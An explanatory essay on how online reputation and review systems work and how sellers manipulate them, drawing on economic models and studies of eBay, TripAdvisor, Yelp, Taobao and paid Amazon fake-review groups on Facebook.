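# Manipulation of Online Reputation and Review Systems

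## What a reputation system is and what it depends on

A reputation system collects reports on past dealings, combines them into a score or record, and shows the result to future customers. Amazon's product stars, Uber's driver ratings, and Airbnb's guest reviews all come from such systems. Older markets had informal versions. *Reputation Systems*, by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, mentions references, gossip, and the complaint tallies that Better Business Bureaus kept.

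Online buyers usually pay before seeing the goods, and ratings address the risks this creates, which are greatest between strangers. The seller may not disclose a known defect, a problem economists call adverse selection, or may cut corners after being paid, which they call moral hazard. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how adverse selection can drive good sellers out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones offer a middling price. The good sellers refuse it and leave, and offers fall again because the remaining sellers are worse.

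The auction site eBay made the best-documented early attempt at a remedy. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, opened the site in September 1995 and at first dealt with complaints himself. In February 1996, after close to 10,000 auctions and a few dozen complaints, he launched a public Feedback Forum. In his launch letter, which eBay has republished, he conceded that some people are dishonest but promised that on the site "those people can't hide."

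Buyers needed a reputation system because they could rarely punish a bad seller by taking their next order elsewhere. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) followed 1,000 eBay sellers for five months of 1999 and found that 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once.

### The stages of a rating

A reputation system first needs a way to identify users. In 1999, new eBay users chose a pseudonym, and the site verified only that buyers' email addresses worked. From October of that year, sellers also had to give a credit card number or pass some other identity check.

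The next requirement is a transaction, although eBay at first let any user rate any other without one. In February 1999 the site began to require that negative ratings refer to a particular sale, and a year later it extended the rule to all ratings. From then on, a false rating required at least the appearance of a sale.

The buyer may then file a report, which on eBay meant a line of text and a score of +1, 0 or −1. Reports were voluntary. In a sample of 36,233 sales, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers rated the seller about 52% of the time and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. By August 2025, according to eBay, about one buyer in three left feedback.

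The opinions of buyers who leave no feedback are hard to know. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) examined more than 44 million eBay transactions from October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute on over 1%, even though a dispute takes more effort. They therefore treated silence as a bad sign and divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's transactions. The average seller scored 64% on this measure, against 99.3% on the usual one. When Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search results to favour sellers who scored well on the new measure, buyers became more likely to come back and buy again.

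eBay has since adopted a policy that treats silence as satisfaction. Since September 2025 it has posted positive feedback itself for American sellers when a tracked parcel arrives on time and the buyer neither rates the sale nor reports a problem. eBay's *Get recognised for great service*, a notice to its Australian sellers, sets the wait at seven days after delivery. A buyer who rates later replaces the automatic message, and a return removes it. Some positive ratings on the site now mean only that a parcel was punctual and nobody complained.

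Aggregation turns the reports into a number. eBay's score was the count of distinct users who had left positive feedback minus the count who had left negative feedback, so a loyal customer counted once. Amazon showed an average instead. Resnick and Zeckhauser tested how much a seller's record predicted, using a statistical model in which p is the chance that a buyer reports a problem with the next sale:

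ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.94 + 0.77 ln(problems + 1) − 0.51 ln(positives + 1)

For a seller with 100 positives and no complaints, the model gives a risk of 0.18%. Three complaints nearly triple that risk, to 0.53%, but would lower the seller's eBay score only from 100 to 97.

A platform's display and ranking choices determine who sees a seller's score. In 1999, eBay's search results listed titles and prices, and buyers had to click to see the seller's score. To find the rare complaints, they had to scroll through all the praise. Many platforms now also use ratings to order their search results, so a rating can affect buyers who never read it. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) notes that a high score typically brings a seller more visibility and more sales.

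In the last stage, reputation affects future sales, which bring new ratings and restart the cycle. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) cites a field experiment in which an established eBay identity earned about 8% more revenue than new ones.

A new seller has trouble entering this cycle because it is hard to win customers without ratings, and ratings come only from customers. This is the cold-start problem. Buyers' caution is reasonable. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's model, a seller with no history has a 1.91% chance of a reported problem, about ten times the figure for the veteran with 100 positives. Newcomers therefore sell less and at lower prices, a cost that Resnick and Zeckhauser call "initiation dues".

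They think the dues help deter cheating, because an honest seller can recover them over years of trading, while someone who plans to cheat and leave has less time to do so. If that is right, easing the cold start for new sellers also weakens the deterrent. Value Added Resource's *New eBay Seller Protections Coming Soon*, a trade-press report, notes that eBay's automatic feedback went first to sellers with fewer than ten ratings, the group subject to these dues.

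### The argument for reputation, and six conditions

Reputation is thought to keep sellers honest because a seller who cheats today loses customers tomorrow. Resnick and colleagues use the political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase "shadow of the future" for the way an expected future constrains behaviour now. Two strangers who will never meet again lack this constraint. A public record restores it, because the next buyer can look up how the seller treated earlier ones.

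In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel (2019) argues that the law should help to improve reputation before anyone relies on it as a substitute for regulation. Arbel is responding to a line of legal and economic thought, shared by Milton Friedman, which holds that consumers need less legal protection if they can find out which sellers are honest. Arbel objects that reviews are a public good. The reviewer does the work of writing and strangers get the benefit, so too few people write, and those who do tend to have had a very good or a very bad experience. Some also distort the truth to look good or to gain by it.

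Resnick and colleagues name three minimum requirements for a reputation system to operate: participants stay long enough to expect future dealings, the system captures and distributes feedback, and buyers take notice of it. The system needs more than this to discipline a seller who is willing to cheat, and most of what can go wrong comes from failing to meet one of six conditions.

1. **Persistent identity.** A bad record deters only a seller who has to keep it. Whitewashing, which means abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, breaks this condition.
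2. **Independent raters, each counted once.** A hundred ratings are worth more than one because a hundred people formed them separately. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities that the system counts as separate people. Real users who agree to praise one another also break the condition. So does selective solicitation, where a seller asks for ratings only from customers likely to give good ones.
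3. **Honest reports.** Fake reviews break this condition outright. Rating inflation, a rise in average scores that comes from raters lowering their standards and not from better service, erodes it without anyone setting out to deceive: once five stars means "no complaints", readers cannot recover what the rater really thought.
4. **Reports about the service itself.** Review bombing breaks this one. It is a burst of ratings, usually negative and mostly from real people, that they post to punish or protest rather than to describe the product.
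5. **Raters able to judge quality.** A diner can judge the soup but not the hygiene of the kitchen. This condition can fail with no manipulation at all, and a seller can exploit the failure by saving money on whatever customers cannot see.
6. **Future business worth more than the gain from cheating.** A seller who is about to retire, or who has one very valuable item to sell, may decide to spend a good name.

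The third condition is weaker in practice than it looks, because a cheating seller can benefit almost as much from buyers not complaining as from false reviews. Resnick and Zeckhauser consider a hypothetical case in which one sale in ten disappoints the buyer through bad luck alone. Given how rare complaints were on eBay, a disappointed buyer would then be only about 3% as likely to leave a negative rating as a happy buyer was to leave a positive one. A seller who cheated in half of all sales could expect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative.

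The market did not collapse, though, and they suggest two reasons. The first is the initiation dues. The second is what they call "stoning", in which buyers may become much readier to give a seller black marks once the seller already has one. They had not yet tested the second idea. They also note that deterrence depends on what sellers believe about the system, so a flawed system may still work as long as sellers believe it does. That seems a fragile basis for trust, since the sellers with the most to gain from cheating have the most reason to find out how the system really works.

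On the fifth condition, Arbel cites a study by Bart de Langhe and colleagues that compared online user ratings with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The average correlation was only 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative. Some of this gap may exist because buyers care about things that a laboratory does not test, rather than because they judge products wrongly. But when only a test can reveal a danger, such as a fault in a car seat, a high average rating from satisfied parents is poor evidence of safety.

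An example shows what the sixth condition requires. If an item sells for $20 and costs the seller $12 to supply, an honest sale earns $8. Taking the money and sending nothing earns $20, which is $12 more, so cheating pays unless the damage to the seller's reputation costs at least $12 in later profit, the profit on one and a half honest sales. If the same seller lists a watch for $2,000 that would cost $1,200 to supply, the extra gain from cheating is $1,200, or the profit on 150 of the $20 items.

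Resnick and Zeckhauser looked for this pattern and did not find it. Price had a tiny and statistically insignificant effect on the rate of reported problems. But 1.18% of feedback was neutral or negative for the 122 sellers with more than 1,000 positives, compared with 0.79% for those with 200 to 999. They offer several explanations, one of which is that the larger sellers were coasting on an established name.

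### Where fake reviews begin

A fake review is presented as a customer's independent opinion, but someone invented it or bought it on condition that it be favourable or hostile. Many misleading reviews fall outside this definition.

A sincere review can be badly biased. A guest who liked the host may forgive a cold room and give five stars, and the review is still the guest's real opinion. A review is harder to classify when a shop owner's sister buys a lamp from him, likes it and praises it online without mentioning that he is her brother. Her review is fake if she invented the opinion to please him, but not if she would have written the same about a stranger's lamp, although even then she is hardly an independent rater.

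A reviewer who receives a free blender, discloses the gift and remains free to criticise the product has not written a fake review either. Readers can take the gift into account, and they may need to, since Garg and Johari cite evidence that even a discount for a review of any kind creates a social obligation to be positive. The borderline case is a company that sets no written condition but sends its next sample only to people who gave the last one four stars or more. Reviewers soon learn that further samples depend on praise, but readers are told only that the product was free.

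Asking for a review is also harmless in itself, and a seller who asks every customer will probably get more representative opinions than one who waits for delighted or furious customers to write. In selective solicitation, the seller first asks "Were you happy with your order?" and sends the review link only to those who answer yes. Every resulting review may be genuine, but the average can be seriously misleading because the seller has filtered out unhappy customers. Inspecting individual reviews will not reveal the deception.

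### How many ratings it takes

The damage that false ratings can do depends on how a site combines them. Suppose a seller has n ratings with mean m and wants to reach a target t on a scale whose maximum is v. After k extra top ratings the mean is (nm + kv)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving gives

k = n(t − m) / (v − t)

If a seller has 40 ratings that average 4.3 stars, 16 more five-star ratings raise the average to 4.5. A seller with 400 ratings and the same average would need 160, so the more ratings a seller has, the harder the average is to manipulate. Raising the first seller's average from 4.3 to 4.8 would take 100 five-star ratings, because each one adds less as the average approaches 5.

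An attacker needs many fewer ratings to hurt a well-rated rival than the rival needs to repair the harm. Four one-star ratings lower the average of the seller with 40 ratings from 4.3 to 4.0.

A median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, takes no account of how extreme a rating is. If the seller's 40 ratings are 18 fives, 17 fours, 4 threes and a two, the mean is 4.3 and the median is 4, and adding the four one-star ratings leaves the median at 4. But a median can still be manipulated. Adding five fives to the original 40 ratings would raise it from 4 to 5, while the mean would rise only to about 4.4.

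The larger drawback is that buyers would learn very little from a median. In an experiment on an online labour market, Garg and Johari found that 80.6% of freelancers received the top star rating. A freelancer with 81 fives in 100 ratings has a median of 5, and it would take 62 hostile ratings to move it. Nearly every other freelancer would also have a median of 5. Tang examines a similar tension in the algorithms that rank web pages and traders, where those more resistant to cheating tend to produce less informative rankings. A modest number of extra ratings can usually shift a score that is fine enough to separate a good seller from a very good one.

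## Why sellers manipulate their ratings

Sixteen extra five-star ratings would take the seller in the earlier example from 4.3 stars to 4.5. Whether the seller buys them depends on what the higher score earns, what the reviews cost, and what the seller loses if the platform finds out. Buying pays when

B > kc + qL

where B is the extra profit from the higher score, k is the number of fake reviews, c is the price of each, q is the chance of detection and L is the loss that follows detection.

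Fake reviews can be very cheap. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, mention people on the freelance site Fiverr who offered to write good or bad hotel reviews for $5. At that price, 16 reviews cost $80. If the seller also sees a 5% chance of losing an account worth $4,000 in future profit, the expected loss adds $200. The reviews must then bring in more than $280 in profit, or 35 sales at $8 each. If the account is worth $40,000, the seller must make more than 260 extra sales. If the seller plans to drop the account next month, the expected penalty is close to nothing.

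The sixth condition, that future business is worth more than the gain from cheating, therefore applies to manipulation as well as to bad service. Manipulation can also encourage bad service, because a seller who can restore a damaged rating by buying reviews at $5 each has less reason to fear disappointing a customer.

Sellers can gain a lot from a higher rating. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School estimated that one more star on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%, according to Nautilus' *One Percenters Control Online Reviews*. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is $50,000 to $90,000 in added revenue, though much less in profit.

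### Thresholds and search rank

A seller rarely needs to raise its average by a whole star to benefit. Suppose a site rounds averages to the nearest half star, and a restaurant has 40 ratings that average 4.2, so readers see 4 stars. Three more five-star ratings lift the average to 4.26, and readers see 4.5. A restaurant with 40 ratings that average 4.3 already shows 4.5 and would need 72 more five-star ratings to show 5. Sellers are most tempted to cheat when their average is just below a cut-off, where $15 of fake reviews buys a visible half star.

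Badges create the same kind of cut-off. Airbnb's Superhost badge requires, among other things, an overall rating of at least 4.8, so a host with 40 ratings averaging 4.75 needs ten more five-star ratings to reach that threshold. Small gains also matter to sellers who are nowhere near a badge, because passing a close competitor by a hundredth of a star may move a listing higher in search results, where more shoppers look.

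Higher placement can also bring in more ratings. *Hijacking online reviews*, a 2026 simulation study, assumes that ordinary users rate honestly but are more likely to evaluate products whose displayed average is already high. Inflating the average early can thus attract real customers the product would not otherwise have had. Their honest ratings may later expose a bad product, but only after the seller has made those sales.

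Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, modelled a platform that attaches a reward to the score itself. In the model, a higher score improves buyers' opinion of the seller and also earns the seller a badge or a better position on the platform. Buyers can learn to distrust a crowded five-star category, so a higher score improves their opinion less, but the seller still receives the platform's reward.

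Imagine 100 sellers. Without manipulation, 40 would show 4.8 stars, and 30% of those are good; 40 would show 4.9, and 70% are good; 20 would show 5.0, and 90% are good. The platform then offers a large bonus for a perfect score, and three-quarters of the sellers in each lower group manipulate their ratings to reach it. Now 80 sellers show 5.0, and 60% of them are good. Only ten still show 4.9, but 70% of those are good, so a 4.9 has become a better sign of quality than a 5.0.

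Nguyen proved that once the bonus is large enough, raising it further makes ratings even less useful, including to buyers who understand how sellers manipulate them. These buyers can correct their opinion of the five-star group, but they cannot tell which sellers in it earned their rating honestly. The proof assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest score face the same cost of manipulation. If the cost were lower for good sellers, manipulation would itself carry some information about quality.

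### When manipulation helps buyers and when it hurts

In *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, Dellarocas (2006) considered two firms that launch competing products at the same time. Buyers can judge the products only after using them. Before buying, they consult a forum of honest but imprecise opinions, to which each firm can add anonymous praise of its own product at a cost. Buyers know that firms do this and allow for it.

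Fake praise can help or hurt buyers, depending on which firm posts more of it. Suppose honest reviews would give the better product a score of 4.2 and the worse one 3.2, give or take some random error. If the better firm adds 0.4 and the worse firm 0.1, the gap widens from 1.0 to 1.3, and random error is less likely to hide it. If the worse firm adds 0.4 and the better firm 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.7. Dellarocas shows more generally that manipulation makes a forum more informative when the amount of it rises steadily with quality, and less informative when it falls with quality.

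Whether better or worse firms manipulate more depends on which of them profit more from additional manipulation. Let V(x, e) be the net profit of a firm with quality x that does an amount e of manipulation. If raising e adds more to V when x is high, economists call V supermodular, and there is an equilibrium in which better firms manipulate more. This could happen if satisfied customers come back, because each customer is then worth more to a good firm. If raising e adds more to V when x is low, V is submodular and worse firms manipulate more. A five-star ceiling makes the second case more likely, because a product that already averages 4.9 has almost no room to rise.

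Even honest firms may have to inflate their ratings. Suppose everyone expects sellers to add 0.2 stars to their scores, so readers subtract 0.2. Readers then correctly judge a seller who inflates a true 4.3 to 4.5, but they take an honest 4.3 for a 4.1. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". In a broad class of cases, if honest opinions are precise enough, every firm would be better off if manipulation were impossible, but a firm that stopped alone would be worse off. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste, and as honest reviews accumulate, firms gain more from such filters than consumers do.

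The argument depends heavily on readers subtracting the right amount from scores. If readers take scores at face value, a seller who inflates by 0.2 takes customers from one who does not, which gives the honest seller an even stronger reason to inflate too.

Other models differ on which firms manipulate more. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) also assumes that consumers cannot tell promotion from real opinion, but finds that makers of worse products spend more on promotion and that consumers make worse choices as a result. In *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020), firms also set prices, which buyers use to judge quality, and both good and bad firms always manipulate to some degree. Theory doesn't settle which firms manipulate more, so evidence on actual firms matters.

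### Evidence from hotels and restaurants

Fake reviews are meant to look real, which makes them hard to count. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier avoided this problem by comparing two travel sites rather than labeling individual reviews as fake. Anyone with an email address could post on TripAdvisor. On Expedia, a reviewer had to have booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a fake review required a purchase and a credit card.

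In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities. For each hotel, they subtracted Expedia's share of one- and two-star reviews from TripAdvisor's, and did the same for five-star reviews. TripAdvisor's users were harsher overall, giving an average of 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia, so a gap between the sites is not enough to show manipulation. A larger gap for hotels with more reason to cheat, or for their neighbours, would be evidence of it.

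Their prediction about who has more reason to cheat comes from the penalty. A fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel that the same company owns. When TripAdvisor learned that an executive of an Irish hotel, the Clare Inn, had solicited positive reviews, it posted a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews from other hotels in the group. In the authors' model, a firm's best amount of self-praise is

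e = p / (2δt)

where p is its price, δ is the damage it suffers if exposed, and t measures how firmly customers prefer one hotel to the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as location. Doubling the damage halves the self-praise. The same formula governs attacks on a rival, with a separate figure for the damage if those come to light.

The evidence of attacks on competitors was clearer. Having an independent hotel within half a kilometre raised the gap in one- and two-star reviews by 4.7 percentage points, compared with having no neighbour. The gap was 2.5 points smaller if a neighbour's owner had several hotels. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of which gave one or two stars. For such a hotel, an independent neighbour with a small owner meant an estimated six additional fake negative reviews.

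The five-star gap, the measure of self-praise, was 2.4 points larger at independent hotels than at chain hotels, and 3.1 points smaller at hotels whose owner had several hotels. Together, these differences imply that an independent hotel with a small owner has about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, compared with an average of 37.

The self-praise result could arise without any cheating if TripAdvisor's users simply like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and the data do not rule this out. Controlling for the hotel's age, class and location cut the estimated effects of ownership and independence on five-star reviews by about half, and the independence effect lost statistical significance after a further control for preferences between the big chains. The evidence of attacks on rivals is stronger, because it is much harder to see why TripAdvisor's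 users would dislike a hotel because the one next door has a small owner. Neither result measures the total amount of fakery, since the method detects only differences between kinds of hotel.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found a similar pattern among restaurants using a different method. Yelp's software filters out reviews it flags as suspicious, and they used these reviews, roughly 16% of the total, as a proxy for fake ones. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, had less apparent fraud. Restaurants were more likely to receive fake negative reviews when they faced more competition, and more likely to post fake positive reviews of themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones.

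A filter can flag sincere, enthusiastic reviews from new accounts, and restaurants with few reviews may receive more of these. To check whether this skewed their results, Luca and Zervas looked at businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

Both studies suggest that sellers respond to the terms in the inequality at the start of this section. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, a 2012 comparison of six review sites, adds evidence about the difficulty of posting, since it estimated more deception on sites where posting was easy and reviews got more exposure. The restaurant results do not show whether good or bad sellers cheat more, because a restaurant with few reviews may be an excellent newcomer, while one that buys praise after a run of bad reviews is more likely to be hiding poor quality.

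### Bought reviews as advertising

One defence of buying reviews is that they are a form of advertising that helps good new sellers overcome the cold-start problem, the difficulty of attracting buyers without existing reviews. The idea goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson, who argued in 1974 that makers of good products advertise more because their customers come back.

The defence rests on the premise that buyers cannot judge quality before a purchase but can afterwards. This is true of a restaurant meal but less true of a food supplement whose effects nobody can feel.

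The premise also requires each new customer to be worth more to a good seller than to a bad one. Suppose a good seller earns $40 from a new customer over several orders, and a bad seller earns $12 from a single order. If $80 of fake reviews brings five customers, the good seller earns $200 and the bad seller only $60, so only the good seller buys the reviews. If they bring 50 customers before honest ratings lower the bad seller's score, the bad seller earns $600 and buys them too. The premise therefore depends on honest ratings lowering that score quickly, and on bad sellers not starting again under new names.

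The defence also depends on fake reviews costing bad sellers at least as much as good ones, which is doubtful. A good seller who expects years of trade loses more from a ban than a bad seller who expects months, so the penalty may be greatest for the good sellers the defence is about.

Finally, buyers must be able to learn something from the spending. When a firm pays for a billboard, buyers can see that it has spent money and infer that it expects repeat business. A firm that buys fake reviews hides the payment, so buyers can learn from it only indirectly, as Dellarocas described, if good sellers inflate their scores more than bad sellers do.

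If the defence is right, the sellers who buy reviews should mostly be new ones with good products, and after they stop buying, their honest ratings should stay high and their sales should hold up. The defence would be seriously weakened if sellers typically bought reviews for established products with poor ratings, or if scores fell and one-star reviews multiplied once the purchases ended. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed purchases of Amazon reviews directly and, as Nguyen reports, found signs that sellers used them mostly for low-quality products.

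### Paying for honest feedback on Taobao

A seller can also pay for reviews openly, without controlling their content. In March 2012 Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, let sellers offer a small rebate to any buyer who left informative feedback. The seller deposited the money in advance. Taobao used software to assess each comment's length and content, including whether it mentioned the product's main features. Buyers who left informative comments received the rebate whether the comments were positive or negative.

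Such an offer should suit good sellers better, because a bad seller who makes it is paying customers to publish detailed complaints. Li, Tadelis and Zhou tested this in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2016), using nearly seven million transactions from September 2012 to February 2013 by 12,857 sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans.

Sellers were more likely to offer the rebate in months when their service was better. Each extra percentage point in their share of positive ratings raised the odds by about 4%. A seller became less likely to offer it after rising in Taobao's grading scheme, which fits the idea that sellers use rebates to build a reputation. Rebates were not used mainly by newcomers, however. Sellers with higher grades offered them more often than sellers with lower grades, perhaps because they knew the site's tools better.

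An item sold nearly 30% more when it carried a rebate, about the effect of a 9% price cut, although the average cash rebate was only 1.4 yuan. The gain was large for phones and jeans and small for memory cards, which buyers have less reason to worry about. The rebate could have attracted buyers who wanted the money or buyers who read the offer as a sign of quality. Ratings that contained no words, which could never earn a rebate, rose by about 14%, so some of the new customers seem to have come because of the sign of quality and not the money.

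The comparison follows the same item over time, so fixed differences between sellers cannot explain the result. Sellers could still produce the result by improving their photographs in the same month they offered a rebate. A rebate also does not necessarily separate good sellers from bad. Li (2010) had earlier described an equilibrium in which both kinds of seller offer a rebate, and buyers learn to tell them apart only from the feedback that follows.

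On Taobao, rebates did not raise the share of positive ratings for a given item. But Li, Tadelis and Zhou cite field experiments on eBay in which paying for feedback of any kind brought sellers more feedback and made it more favourable. They also note that some Taobao sellers put slips in their parcels offering money only for positive feedback, which is buying fake reviews as defined here.

The Taobao result supports one part of the advertising argument, that good sellers will pay to have customers judge them. The result does not extend to fake reviews, because the rebate worked as a signal by exposing the seller to criticism, and fake reviews dilute criticism.

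### The platform's own incentives

Taobao designed its scheme to get more informative comments, but platforms do not always benefit from accurate reviews. *Combat AI With AI*, a 2023 paper on fake restaurant reviews, cites earlier research for the claim that platforms themselves tend to circulate fake reviews to increase traffic. A platform that takes a commission can also profit by doing little about other people's fakes, since it earns money immediately when a flattering score wins a sale.

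The platform loses money later, when disappointed buyers leave. Suppose it earns $2 on each order, and a buyer who leaves would have placed 20 more. Each departure costs it $40, so inflated scores are profitable as long as fewer than one in 20 of the extra sales drives a buyer away. In Nosko and Tadelis's search experiment on eBay, buyers who were shown better sellers were more likely to return, which suggests that such losses are real. But a dominant platform may lose few buyers, because they have nowhere comparable to go, and a manager judged on this quarter's sales may ignore later losses.

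Strict checks also immediately reduce the number of reviews a platform receives. The hotels in the study by Mayzlin and colleagues had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor, which didn't require proof of a stay, as on Expedia. TripAdvisor's revenue depended largely on traffic. In 2011, it earned 35% of its revenue from advertising that sent its visitors to Expedia, which then had the same owner. Requiring proof of a stay would have reduced fake reviews, but it would also have reduced the number of reviews that attracted those visitors.

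A platform that acts against manipulation may not reduce it. In *Manipulation for Competition*, a model of rival manufacturers, a stricter policy changes the behaviour of both the better and the worse firm, and can lead the worse one to manipulate more. A platform also raises the value of the fake reviews it is trying to remove when it gives badges and top positions to the highest scores.

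## The market for fake reviews and its effects

A seller who wants fake Amazon reviews can find reviewers by searching on Facebook. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied this trade in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). They sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers were recruiting reviewers for their products, then tracked those products on Amazon. Because the sellers openly stated what they wanted to buy, the researchers did not have to infer manipulation from suspicious patterns, as most earlier researchers had.

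### How a seller buys a review

Sherry He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023), includes a version of the study. Between late March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 active Facebook groups trading in fake reviews on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, though many people probably belonged to several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

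The seller posts photos of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after PP", where PP means PayPal. An interested member sends the seller a private message. The seller accepts only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and have reviewed products before. A direct link might help Amazon detect the arrangement, so the seller tells the reviewer which words to search for and which photo to look for. The reviewer then finds the listing as any shopper would and pays for the product.

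The reviewer then posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. Only after the review appears does the seller refund the price through PayPal, usually also covering the sales tax and PayPal's fee. Sellers also offered cash for about 15% of products, averaging $6.24 and never exceeding $15. The reviewer keeps the product and in many cases has not opened it before posting the review.

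Some businesses use brokers to recruit reviewers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes specialised websites that sell fake reviews and coordinate the people or bots who post them.

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label offers little protection against this trade. The label means that the reviewer bought the item on Amazon, which is true of these reviews, but the seller later returns the money through PayPal, outside Amazon's payment system. Among reviews of the products in the study, 98% of those Amazon later deleted carried the label, as did 96% of those it left up. Requiring a purchase raises the cost of a fake review without making the reviewer independent of the seller. For the same reason, the comparison that Mayzlin and colleagues used for hotels would not work on Amazon.

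### What a review costs

A review bought this way costs far more than the $5 hotel reviews on Fiverr. Suppose an item sells for $25, costs $15 to make, and is in a category where Amazon keeps 8% of the price. The seller pays the reviewer about $27.40, including tax and PayPal's fee, and receives $23 from Amazon for the sale. The seller loses about $4.40 in cash plus the $15 product, or $19.40 in all. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 more sales.

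He's dissertation gives the general formula. If the seller offers no cash on top of the refund, the number of additional sales needed to pay for one review is

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

where λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is the sales tax rate, F is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. The example uses a tax of 6.56% and a PayPal fee of 2.9%.

A better-made product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make needs 8.1 additional sales per review to break even, because each review costs its seller more and each sale earns less. When the gross margin (λ) is about 63%, one additional sale is enough, and cheap imports often have margins that large. The defence of fake reviews as advertising requires good sellers to gain more from them than bad ones, but here higher production costs reduce the better seller's gain. However, the formula leaves out the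 risk of punishment, and a better product might win more sales from each review.

Attacking a rival's product is much less attractive than buying praise for one's own. To leave a one-star review with a verified purchase on a rival's $25 product, the attacker pays the full price and gets nothing back from Amazon. Any customers the rival loses may also go to many other sellers rather than to the attacker. This may explain why there was strong evidence of attacks on hotels on TripAdvisor, which did not require reviewers to have stayed at the hotel, while the reviews traded on Facebook were positive.

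### Who bought reviews and what they gained

The researchers identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, choosing posts regardless of product type. They treated a seller's first and last posts as the start and end of a campaign. The median campaign lasted six days, although a few long ones raised the average to 23. They recorded new reviews daily and checked each product's Best Seller Rank, Amazon's ranking by recent sales, twice a week. Amazon does not publish unit sales, so for some products the assistants worked them out from stock levels, which they checked every two days by adding units to a shopping cart until the site showed how many were in stock.

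Most of these products had been on sale for months and had high ratings. The median product was about five months old and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars, compared with 4.3 for competitors on the same search pages. Sellers recruited reviewers for only 94 products during the products' first month on Amazon. Almost none of the products came from well-known brands, though such brands may buy reviews through more private channels. Some of the high ratings may have come from earlier recruiting campaigns that the researchers did not see.

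When a fake review campaign began, the weekly average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Ratings began to fall after two weeks. In a statistical comparison that included competitors, the estimated rise was about 0.11 stars, roughly half the rise in the raw averages.

These ratings come from new reviews. The average that shoppers saw also included older reviews, so it moved less. By the formula in the first section, a product with 45 ratings averaging 4.4 needs nine more five-star ratings to reach 4.5. Buying those would cost the maker of the $15 product about $175.

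Products also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for two months after the campaign. Average sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week, but this included purchases by the paid reviewers. Many sellers cut prices or bought more advertising at the same time, so the increase alone does not show how much the reviews contributed.

To isolate the effect of the fake reviews, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than normal and without its usual delay. Sellers who had begun recruiting reviewers around that date had chosen to buy reviews, as other sellers had, but got little benefit from them. After matching products by age, rating and number of reviews, the researchers compared 48 products affected by the purge with 987 whose sellers began recruiting at other times.

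The sales rank of products caught by the purge worsened by about 22%, while that of the other products improved by about 16%. From a starting rank of 10,000, a purged product would slip to about 12,200 and one of the others would climb to about 8,400. The researchers' 2021 summary, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, gives the 16% as the overall effect, but the gap between the two groups is 31%. The larger figure is the better estimate if the purged products show what would have happened to the others without fake reviews. That is plausible, because sellers tended to start campaigns when their sales were already falling. Both figures measure changes in rank, not in units sold.

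Changes in prices and advertising did not differ noticeably between the two groups, and repeating the analysis with false purge dates produced no gap. But the result depends on only 48 purged products, and the purge coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The analysis accounts for shocks that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for a sudden rise in demand for some kinds of goods.

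The researchers did not observe profits, so it is harder to say how much sellers earned. At $8 a sale, four additional sales a week would bring in $32, less than the cost of two reviews, and some of those sales were to the reviewers. The true gain was probably larger, because sales might have kept falling without the campaign and the better search position outlasted it. Even so, a seller with an ordinary margin could easily lose money.

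Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers the researchers had seen recruiting fake reviewers, compared with 23% on other products. The median time before deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, so most campaigns had finished long before Amazon acted. The researchers did not see Amazon ban the sellers or push their products down in search results.

### What happened when the buying stopped

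As He and colleagues report, the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after a seller's last recruiting post, and sales also fell. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and rose more sharply for products with fewer than 50 reviews before the campaign. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months later.

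This is serious evidence against the view that bought reviews work like advertising for good new products. Only about one product in ten was new and had few reviews. These products had the largest initial increase in sales, but new products later drew the most one-star ratings.

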